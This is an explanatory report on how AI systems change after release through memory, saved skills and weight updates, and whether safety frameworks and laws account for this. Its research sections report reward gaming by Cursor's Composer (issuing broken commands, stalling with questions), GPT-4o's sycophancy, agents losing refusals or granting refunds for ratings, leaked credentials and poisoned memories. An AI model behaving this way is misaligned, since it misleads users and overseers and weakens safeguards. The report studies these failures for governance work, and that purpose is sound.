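# Do AI safety frameworks and AI laws cover systems that keep learning after release?

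## What can change in an AI system after release?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, in which they promise to test for particular dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and to add safeguards or hold back a release if the tests find them. Legislators have begun to require similar measures in the European Union's AI Act and in state laws in California and New York. Both the frameworks and the laws rely on tests of one fixed version of a product. This approach suits the way laboratories have released AI so far, but it is much less suited to continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new information after its original training without being retrained from scratch.

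The leading general-purpose products do not learn continually in this full sense, but they do change in more limited ways after release. Telling these kinds of change apart requires a few terms.

### The model and the system around it

Here, a model is a trained neural network. Its weights define it. They are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A system is a model together with its memory, tools, standing instructions, filters and interface. Someone using a chat window or a code editor with an AI assistant is using a system.

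In *Context Scaling*, Qiu (2026) writes a model as $P_\theta(d \mid c)$, the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ produces the output $d$ given the input, or context, $c$. The context is everything the system gives the model for that response, including the user's question, instructions the user never sees, and files the software has fetched. Any change to the system after release must act on $\theta$, on $c$, or on the software that prepares $c$ and carries out $d$.

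Safety testers want to know what a model or system can do (its capability) and what it tends to do (its propensity). A coding assistant may be able to write a working exploit and still refuse nearly every request for one. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) uses this distinction to separate two ways in which learning after release could go wrong. A model might acquire an ability it lacked when its developer tested it, such as conducting a cyberattack, or a bias that the developer had trained away might come back.

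The EU AI Act uses "provider" for the party that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and "deployer" for the party that uses a system under its own authority. One product can involve more than one provider. For example, if a firm licenses a laboratory's model and builds a coding assistant on it, the laboratory is the provider of the model, the firm is the provider of the assistant, and a software house that gives the assistant to its engineers is the deployer.

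### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

For almost every large language model, developers train the model, stop adjusting its weights, test the frozen result and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why the freeze matters. When a government institute tests whether a model helps with biological weapons, its experts make increasingly sophisticated requests, measure how much dangerous information the model returns, and write a report. Their findings also apply to the model the public will use, because it has the same weights as the one they tested.

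Using the model does not change its weights $\theta$, so a given input has the same probability of producing each possible answer in December as in June, though individual answers may vary. The evidence from testing therefore holds until the developer releases new weights, and the developer can test again then.

An AI system can change after release even if its model does not. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue that people should judge the deployed system. They describe a released assistant that chooses when to look something up, consult its memory, call a larger model or ask a human, so an outdated document or the wrong memory can cause a failure as easily as the network can. They also note that a model update can silently alter behaviour that someone has already validated. Customers often cannot tell whether a model has changed since release, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance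 Initiative acknowledges that outsiders get very little information about how often developers update a model.

### Four kinds of change

Changes after release fall into four kinds, which differ in who brings them about and in how hard they are to reverse.

| Kind of change | What it alters | Who causes it | Who can see it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Information about a user or past work, outside the weights | The user, or the system as it works | The provider, and the user if the product displays the entries | Yes, by deleting the entry |
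| Skill store | Saved procedures, code or tools | The agent as it completes tasks, sometimes the user | Anyone with access to the saved files | Mostly, by deleting the skill and whatever depends on it |
| Discrete update | Weights or standing instructions | The developer | The developer, and others if it announces the change | Yes, if the developer kept the old version |
| Continual weight updates | Weights, repeatedly | Users' behaviour and the provider's training process together | The provider, by testing each new version | Only wholesale, by restoring old weights |

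Suppose a software company rents a hosted coding assistant that at first remembers nothing between sessions. The provider then adds stored memory, as several labs have done with their chat products. An engineer mentions that her team keeps its tests in an unusual folder, and that she is tired of the assistant asking for permission before every step. The assistant saves both remarks, and the next morning the software places them in the context before her first question. In Qiu's terms, $c$ has changed and $\theta$ has not. The note about the folder is harmless, but the note about permission shifts a propensity, since the assistant may now delete a file that it would have asked about the day before. The engineer can delete that note so that the next session starts without it, but doing so won't restore a file the assistant has already deleted.

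Next the provider gives the assistant a skill store. On one long job the assistant works out how to build the company's product, copy it to a test server and restart the service, and it saves the procedure as a script. After a few months it has a hundred scripts. The model's weights are still the ones the provider tested, but the assistant can now do in one step work it used to fail at, so the system has become more capable without any change to the model. Anyone at the software house with access to the folder can read the scripts, though probably not many do. Deletion works here too, but a later script may call an earlier one or contain a copy of it.

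The third change is a routine, discrete update in which the provider replaces the model but keeps the product's name. Cursor, an AI code editor, once replaced the model behind Tab, its feature for predicting a programmer's next edit, with a new one called Fusion. It rolled Fusion out to all users in an ordinary release of the application, and programmers kept using the same key. (Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) Customers can tell which weights they are using from a dated label such as GPT-4-0613, but not from a product name. The provider can go back to the old weights if it has kept them, while the software house can usually only complain. Sometimes even the provider has little control. OpenAI had planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November 2026, but granted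 a temporary extension that day. A cut-off would have removed those models from the product without any decision by Cursor.

The last kind of change is the nightly weight update. Each evening the provider gathers the model's suggestions that engineers at all its customers accepted, rejected or corrected, uses them to adjust the weights, and serves the adjusted model in the morning. If some of those engineers work in security and respond well to clear explanations of how an exploit works, the model may become better at explaining exploits without anyone having decided that it should. Nobody can see this by looking at the weights, because small shifts in millions of numbers don't show how the model's behavior has changed. The provider has to think to test for it.

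A provider can undo a change to a model's weights by restoring an earlier version, but this also erases everything the model has since learned from every customer. Removing one item and keeping the rest is harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that nobody knows how to do it reliably, and according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, removing one specific fact from a model without damaging the rest remains an open research problem. Neither source supports the claim with an experiment, and Search Engine Journal is a trade publication for search marketers. The difficulty is still to be expected, because a network generally spreads what it learns over many weights that also serve other purposes.

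Some recent work points towards repairing models directly. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised a small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of that model's weights (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). The flaw was already known, however, and according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the models that Astra repaired were thousands of times smaller than Astra itself. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher outside the project, thought the skill probably came from Astra's training on earlier human experiments of the same kind. An unwanted habit that a large model has picked up from its users would be harder to repair, since somebody must first notice it.

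### How far weight updates have reached products

The best-documented product that learns from use is Cursor's Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes its training by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject each suggestion it shows. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores -0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of acceptance, showing it scores on average $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

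The method gives a correct update only if the data come from the model being trained. Cursor therefore has to release the updated model to users after each adjustment to get usable data for the next one, which makes release a step in training. Jain said a full round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas most other providers ship a new model as a named release every few months.

By March 2026 Cursor was also retraining Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, on data from its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for regressions, and deploys it if it passes. In a live comparison, the retrained model's edits stayed in users'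 code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

In that work, Composer's propensities shifted twice between versions in ways that Cursor did not intend, both times through ordinary use. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could lose nothing on code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues say that this habit would have sharply reduced how often Composer edited anything if they had left it alone. They caught it through monitoring and changed the reward.

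Cursor's practice meets the definition of continual weight updates because the weights change repeatedly, from use, while the product stays in service. It is a mild case, since every user of a given version gets the same weights, those weights stay fixed for the hours they are in use, and the company runs tests before each release. The tests it describes check that the product has not become worse at coding, and it mentions no test for dangerous capabilities. The published figures predate the sale to SpaceX, so the current pace of updates may differ.

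Other firms sell the method to customers. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, lets clients connect an openly available model to their work applications, collect data on its performance, and have the platform retrain it automatically. Trajectory's founders say a human keeps control of the training. The legal-software company Harvey and the finance company Rogo use the platform to teach models contract analysis and business valuation. In these cases, the business that adapts the model initiates the weight changes, rather than the laboratory that first trained it.

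In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend wrote that none of the frontier laboratories, the few companies that train the most capable general models, had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. A month earlier Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, had listed continual learning among the fundamental challenges that language models still faced. The central obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task gets worse at old ones. It can also lose its training to refuse harmful requests.

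*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, proposes a scheduled offline phase in which a model moves what it has learned from its context into lasting weights, which existing models cannot do. During a "wake" phase, the model holds new information in fast, temporary components. During a "sleep" phase, it takes no input. It transfers the information into previously dormant parts of the network, so that new facts do not overwrite old ones, and then trains on synthetic examples it has generated. When the researchers taught a model to translate one unfamiliar language after another, it lost the earlier languages under conventional methods but kept them almost intact under the new one. The design would also make corrections easier before each sleep phase, because the new information would not yet be in the lasting weights.

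Google Research promoted the method on 27 October 2026. Search Engine Journal points out that the experiments used open models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights, that the new facts came from documents, not users' conversations, and that Google gave no sign of putting the method into its product Gemini. Nobody outside the team had replicated the results.

A model can also edit its own weights. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors posted a preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights changed some of them. The Rio Times reports that in eight sessions the model submitted three edits and withdrew five, and that its best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The researchers want a person to approve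 every model made this way. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has set up Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. So far this is only a goal, which he and his co-founder describe in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

The laboratories' releases still follow the older pattern. In late November 2026, thezvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, two named versions with a model card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a release. Probably no leading general-purpose model was learning from its users in December 2026, but this inference rests on what the companies have announced. Outsiders would have trouble telling if a laboratory were quietly retraining a model on its users' reactions every few weeks.

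## Do released systems change enough to outdate their safety assessments?

A snapshot assessment is a safety assessment of one fixed version of a model or system at one time. It goes out of date if the released system starts to behave in ways that matter for safety and that the assessors did not see. There is now fair evidence that this happens, but nearly all of it concerns what systems tend to do rather than whether they gain dangerous abilities.

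### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put its model GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept updating it under the same name. The update that reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described these effects a week after the release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

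Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and experienced staff spent time talking to it. It also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, which mostly covered malicious users trying to cause direct harm and sensitive subjects such as suicide. Finally, it gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and usage. Some of the staff testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the automated scores were good and the users liked it. No test in its release process measured sycophancy, even though people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while.

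OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for the next two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some or all users therefore had the faulty version for about five days.

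OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own. They included fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. The post gives no data for either claim and no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became.

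OpenAI tested the new weights before release, but its tests did not measure the tendency that had changed, so this was not quite a case of an assessment going out of date. A rule that only required it to assess each new version would probably have made no difference. The case also matters for continual weight updates, because part of the problem came from rewarding the model for users' approval. Cursor's coding models also learn from users' reactions, and OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favor agreeable answers.

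### Does memory make models more agreeable?

Stored memory is harder to assess before release than an update, because each user fills it with something different. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested its effect using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, making an average of 90 queries each.

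The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that they were. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user was at fault. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversation history, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student that a model had extracted from that history.

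| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

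In three of the five models, the profile had a far larger effect than the conversations it summarized. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction supplied with the profile, which told the model to personalize its answers, mattered more than the facts about the user. Unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment shows that the context around a question can change the answer a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the change is due to memory itself.

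*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that developers have solved the problem since GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test above. The researchers connected GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models to three commercial memory services, and fed the services invented conversations in which a user held a mistaken belief. They then counted how often a model switched from a correct answer, given without context, to the answer the user's mistake implied. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could see the whole conversation and 41.2% when it saw only what one service, Mem0, had saved. On science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

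The likely cause is that these services save what the user claimed and drop the assistant's correction. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Accurate memories also helped models that had started out wrong, so memory seems to push a model towards whatever the memory contains.

Neither team could tell how often this happens to ordinary users. Bensal and colleagues built every conversation around an error. Jain and colleagues had to make their own memory profiles, because developers don't offer their chat products' memory features through the programming interfaces that experiments use.

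### Does memory make agents less safe over time?

A long memory can make an assistant agree too readily, and it may also lead the assistant to disclose something it learned in another context, such as one patient's details in a reply to another patient. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied whether this disclosure problem gets worse as harmless memories accumulate.

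Their first attempt shows why the effect of memory is hard to measure. They ran an email agent on one mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, containing 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001. The count of unsafe replies climbed steadily both for this agent and for one with no memory, because Enron was heading for collapse and its email was growing in volume and sensitivity. Anyone who monitors a released product by watching its failures over time could likewise mistake a change in its inputs for an effect of memory.

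The researchers therefore froze the agent's memory at successive points, gave it the same requests each time, and repeated every request with no memory. They counted a failure only if the agent failed with memory, succeeded without it, and had taken the unsafe content from its memory. They simulated a medical practice and a university registrar's office, with about 4,000 interactions each. The failure rate reached 0.3 to 0.5 for memory designs that searched widely through past interactions, but mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for a design that relied on recent exchanges.

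Those rates are much too high to represent everyday risk, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests produced the same upward trend at lower rates.

They found a similar trend in newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4) running as agents directly on a developer's computer. They filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer chatter and checked whether it exposed secret credentials while doing an ordinary task. Exposure rose with the length of the memory in all seven combinations of model and agent software. Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 0.10 (two of the 20 test tasks) in one piece of software and reached 0.30 (six tasks) in the other. The numbers are small, but an assessor who tests a new agent with an empty memory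 is testing it in the state that was safest in this experiment.

### Agents that learn from their own work

Some agents also save strategies, tools or procedures that they judge useful. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined "misevolution" for cases where this self-improvement goes wrong, and looked for it in changes to memory, tools, workflow and weights.

In a memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large openly available model, worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and summarized strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the experiment and 54.4% afterwards, with the strategies in its context. The share of requests on which it produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references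 raised refusals only to 66.9%.

Such a change can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent behaved safely until around round 60, when its behavior suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. A check at round 50 would have found no problem. The timing means little because this was a single simulation with ten test questions at each check, but an agent could plausibly change between two assessments by learning a single bad lesson.

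Shao and colleagues also gave leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, histories in which some action had earned good ratings. In more than 60% of cases the models repeated such an action even where it harmed the user or the business, and they never did so without the history. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the figure is evidence of how a bad history can affect models, but not of how often one arises.

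Even a change that looks harmless can weaken refusals. An automatic optimizer changed a coding agent's workflow so that it made three attempts and picked the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one. The agent's refusal rate was already low before the change, so this is weaker evidence than the memory result.

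Shao and colleagues report that agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average when they had made and saved a tool for a harmless job and then met a riskier one. That figure does not measure whether unsafe behavior increased. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about saved skills. The researchers wiped everything between tasks except the agent's library of saved skills, so any lasting change in behavior had to come through the library.

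A user might ask an agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard procedure. If someone asks weeks later for the standard setup on a fresh copy of the project, the agent may follow the saved skill and leak the settings, though that person asked for nothing harmful. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into a later session of harmless tasks.

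The test was harsh, since nine of the 21 tasks in every sequence were malicious, and it used one model, MiniMax-M2.7, to power all the agents. The harm was also fairly easy to reduce. On one agent, a filter that checked skills both when the agent saved them and when it retrieved them cut harm in the later session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

### Repeated changes to the weights

The evidence on continual weight updates comes mostly from small models. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights that had trained themselves on coding problems they had created. All of them gave fewer safe answers after the training, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers then repeated the training on the smaller models, testing them every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden collapse of the customer-service agent.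 A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the coding training.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested something closer to a product that keeps learning new tasks. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in succession (writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions), in all six possible orders. After each task, they measured how often the model complied with 240 harmful requests. Both models ended up complying more often than before the training, and the size of the increase depended on the order, especially on which task came last. So an assessor could not predict the result by testing each update on its own.

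The two researchers also tried to prevent the damage. Mixing examples of proper refusals into the training lowered Mistral's harmful compliance to an average of 51.1 percentage points below its original level, but the model then refused 53.4 points more of the harmless requests that looked dangerous. A gentler method, which penalized the model for drifting from its original outputs on a fixed set of examples, largely preserved the original behavior. Harmful compliance was 5.4 points lower and needless refusals were 5.1 points higher. A developer that continually updates weights could use a similar method but would have to choose the examples in advance.

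Earlier research had linked refusal to a particular direction in a model's internal activity. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that this direction could shift a good deal in a model that had become safer. Assessors therefore could not monitor safety just by checking that the direction stays the same, and would still have to test the model's behavior.

Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B date from 2024 or earlier and are far smaller than the models behind leading products. Larger models may retain their safety training better, or a laboratory's own methods may protect it, but no experiment here settles either question. The closest evidence from a deployed system is Cursor's Composer, which twice learned unwanted behaviors from its users' reactions, but those behaviors involved avoiding difficult work rather than complying with harmful requests.

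### Gains in dangerous capability

The evidence so far concerns propensity, whereas safety frameworks are mostly about dangerous capability. There is almost no direct evidence that systems gain such capability through memory, saved skills or learning in use, and none of the experiments above tested for it. The Qwen coding agent produced more harmful code after three rounds, when it was refusing much less often, but the result doesn't show that it had become better at writing malicious software.

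The indirect evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, collects cases in which people got more out of a model without changing its weights. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate attack system around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A developer testing the model alone might have missed what it could do in these systems.

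But skilled people built those systems on purpose, and they did not emerge from a product accumulating memories of its users. Goemans and colleagues treat continual learning as a limit that may emerge in the coming years, but they do not measure it. The closest indirect evidence is a finding by Mao and colleagues that learned skills raised agents' success at harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations. Finding a security flaw has a lot in common with ordinary debugging, so it would be a little surprising if saved skills helped only with harmless work. Even this indirect evidence is missing for biology.

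A change in propensity can still undermine an assessment of dangerous capability, depending on why the developer thought the release was safe. If testers found that a model could not give useful help with a weapon even when it complied with requests, a later drop in refusals matters less. If they found that it could help, and the developer released it because it reliably refused, a drop in refusals like the Qwen agent's removes the developer's reason for thinking the release was safe, even if the model has learned nothing new about weapons.

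## What have OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published about the safety of memory features?

Stored memory probably reaches more people than any other kind of change to AI systems after release. ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer some form of memory to free users. The three companies explain in detail what their products remember and how to delete it, but they have published much less about how memory affects their products' behavior. Anthropic named three risks it had tested for when it launched memory for individual subscribers in 2025, and Google listed known failures in 2026, but neither company said how often problems occurred.

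### From saved notes to a profile of the user

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user could ask ChatGPT to remember something, or ChatGPT could pick up details by itself, such as that the user has a toddler who loves jellyfish. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) found that OpenAI had given the model a tool called "bio", and that whatever the model wrote to it appeared in the context of later conversations. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI then extended the feature to paying subscribers outside Europe and South Korea. OpenAI extended it to free users on 5 September 2024.

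A bigger change came on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved notes. Plus and Pro subscribers got this first, and free users got a lighter version in June. People who had already opted out of memory stayed opted out, which implies that the feature was on by default for everyone else. Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and it later listed better use of memory among the changes that may have contributed to the sycophancy.

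OpenAI also developed a process it calls "dreaming", in which ChatGPT goes through a user's chat history in the background and picks out what to remember. By June 2026, this process had supplemented the saved notes for about a year, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. OpenAI then introduced a new version that also keeps a written summary up to date (Thurrott, 2026). The old saved notes went stale and could contradict each other. Depending on the account, the new version can also use files and connected apps, according to Kosmo.

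Anthropic introduced memory later and more cautiously. On 11 September 2025 it released the feature to Team and Enterprise customers, who had to switch it on. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams* describes a single summary that the user can read and edit, with a separate memory for each project to keep confidential discussions out of unrelated work. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got memory on 23 October.

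Anthropic has since announced, in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, that memory is on by default for individual users on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Ordinary chats now share it with Claude Cowork, which carries out longer tasks on a user's behalf, and Claude now updates its memory during a conversation instead of afterwards. *Claude Unified Memory Changes What Your Agents Actually Know* (2026), a post by the software vendor Hyrax, dates the change to 25 August 2026.

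Google added memory to Gemini in smaller steps, according to its *Release Notes* (2026). Subscribers could ask Gemini to save facts about them from 19 November 2024, and Gemini could look back at their past chats from 12 February 2025. In August 2025 Gemini started learning preferences from past chats without being asked, and Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* says this setting was on by default. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the feature was available to free and paying users in some countries, but Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, a later post for Canada, describes the 2025 launch as being for paying subscribers.

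Personal Intelligence, which Google announced in January 2026, goes further than a list of notes. If a user connects Gmail, Photos, YouTube or Search, Gemini can search them for anything relevant to a request. Google left the feature off by default. In March 2026 Google also let users import a summary of what another company's assistant had stored about them, so Gemini may start with a memory that a different model wrote under rules Google did not set.

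The same memories are now available to products that can take actions as well as chat. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and have their own cloud computers. A month later some users could text their dot, which has the same memory and connected apps there as in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A passing remark in a chat could therefore affect what an agent with access to the user's email does.

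### What came with each launch

The table lists the main launches. The last column covers safety information from the company's announcement or, for the two June 2026 launches, from press accounts.

| Launch | What the product remembers or consults | On by default? | What the user can see and delete | Safety information at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories, 2024 | Notes the user requests and details ChatGPT picks up | Apparently | Every note | One short paragraph on bias and sensitive information |
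| ChatGPT chat history, April 2025 | Insights from all past chats | Yes, unless the user had opted out of memory | An on/off switch; users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers | Controls only |
| ChatGPT's new version of "dreaming", June 2026 | A summary that updates itself | Unclear | The summary; full removal also requires deleting its sources | Scores for usefulness |
| Claude memory, September and October 2025 | A summary, separate for each project | No | The whole summary | In September, a promise of more testing; in October, a paragraph on tests |
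| Claude shared memory, August 2026 | Short files on topics, shared with Cowork | Yes for individual plans | Every file | Rules on sensitive topics |
| Gemini saved info, November 2024 | Facts the user asks it to save | Only saves on request | Every entry | Controls only |
| Gemini past chats, August 2025 | Preferences and details from past chats | Yes | An on/off switch and the chats themselves | Privacy controls |
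| Gemini Personal Intelligence, January 2026 | Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search | No | Which apps are connected | A paper with safeguards and known failures |
| Gemini Live, June 2026 | Past chats and some connected apps | Follows the user's existing settings | As for text chats | A change to a support page |

The last row, on Gemini Live, the spoken version of the assistant, has the least published material. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026), Google updated a support page at some point after its May conference to list this new ability. The update changed the system for people who talk to Gemini, but Google treated it as a detail of the settings.

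Users also have less control over memory than the settings pages suggest. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not delete the memories that came from it, so a user has to delete both, according to Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help center. ChatGPT can show the sources behind a personalized answer, but OpenAI acknowledges that this display may leave out some of what affected the answer. Kosmo adds that turning memory off leaves old chats in place, so ChatGPT can draw on them again if the user turns memory back on.

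Memories can also end up in a model's weights. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it might use people's content, including memories, to improve its models unless they opted out or had a Team or Enterprise account. According to Google's paper *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), the company does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but it does train on prompts, responses, and the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini used to produce an answer. In these cases, stored memory is used in a later discrete update, and users who then delete an entry cannot expect the model to lose what it learned from that entry.

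### The tests the companies describe

In a short paragraph on safety in its 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it was taking steps to assess and reduce bias, and to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive facts, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. The paragraph covers what goes into memory, but not whether a model that remembers someone gives them worse advice or refuses fewer harmful requests. OpenAI's updates of September 2024, April 2025 and June 2025, posted at the top of the same page, describe availability and controls and mention no further tests.

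Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reports OpenAI's internal results for the June 2026 system. Factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8%, adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. These scores measure how useful the memory is. A system that follows a user's preferences more closely could also be more inclined to agree with that user when the user is wrong, and none of the three scores measures that.

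Anthropic came closest to testing for that problem. Before it gave memory to individual subscribers, it checked whether the feature could "reinforce harmful patterns in conversations", make Claude too accommodating, or help people get around its safeguards. Independent researchers have found these kinds of failures in experiments with memory. Anthropic said its tests found areas where Claude's responses needed work, and that it adjusted how memory functions as a result.

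Anthropic described its memory tests and adjustments in one paragraph of a product announcement. The paragraph does not give the number of conversations, the length of the memories or the rate of bad responses before and after the adjustments, so an outsider cannot tell whether the problem was large or whether the fix worked. Axios could only repeat the company's assurance in *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025). When Anthropic merged the memories of chat and Cowork the following year, its announcement described no tests, although memory could now affect an agent's actions as well as its replies.

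Google's paper is longer and discusses mistakes more openly. Venkatachary writes that Gemini tends to rely too heavily on one fact about a user, which he calls "tunnel vision". For example, a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets a tour of coffee shops. In testing, Gemini also mistook a relative's interests for the user's. It may suggest an anniversary dinner to someone who has divorced, and it sometimes forgets a correction within a week. These mistakes mostly make Gemini less helpful, but some could cause harm, for instance if it attributed a relative's illness to the user. The paper gives no error rates.

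The safeguards in Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* mostly concern privacy. Google encrypts the data, leaves the connections off until a user turns them on, and trains Gemini not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. Google also notes that users need not send their data anywhere else because Google already has it. This reasonably addresses concerns about leaks, but not about what Gemini does with the data. Attackers can also tamper with stored memory, and a false entry can affect every later conversation that draws on it.

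### Where companies held memory back

Anthropic limited memory at launch for safety reasons. In September 2025 it wrote that memory "introduces new safety considerations", released the feature only on workplace plans, designed it to avoid sensitive conversations, and promised more testing before expanding it. Individual subscribers got access six weeks later. People tend to tell an assistant different things at home than at work, so it made sense to start with workplaces, where a bad memory was likely to be about routine work.

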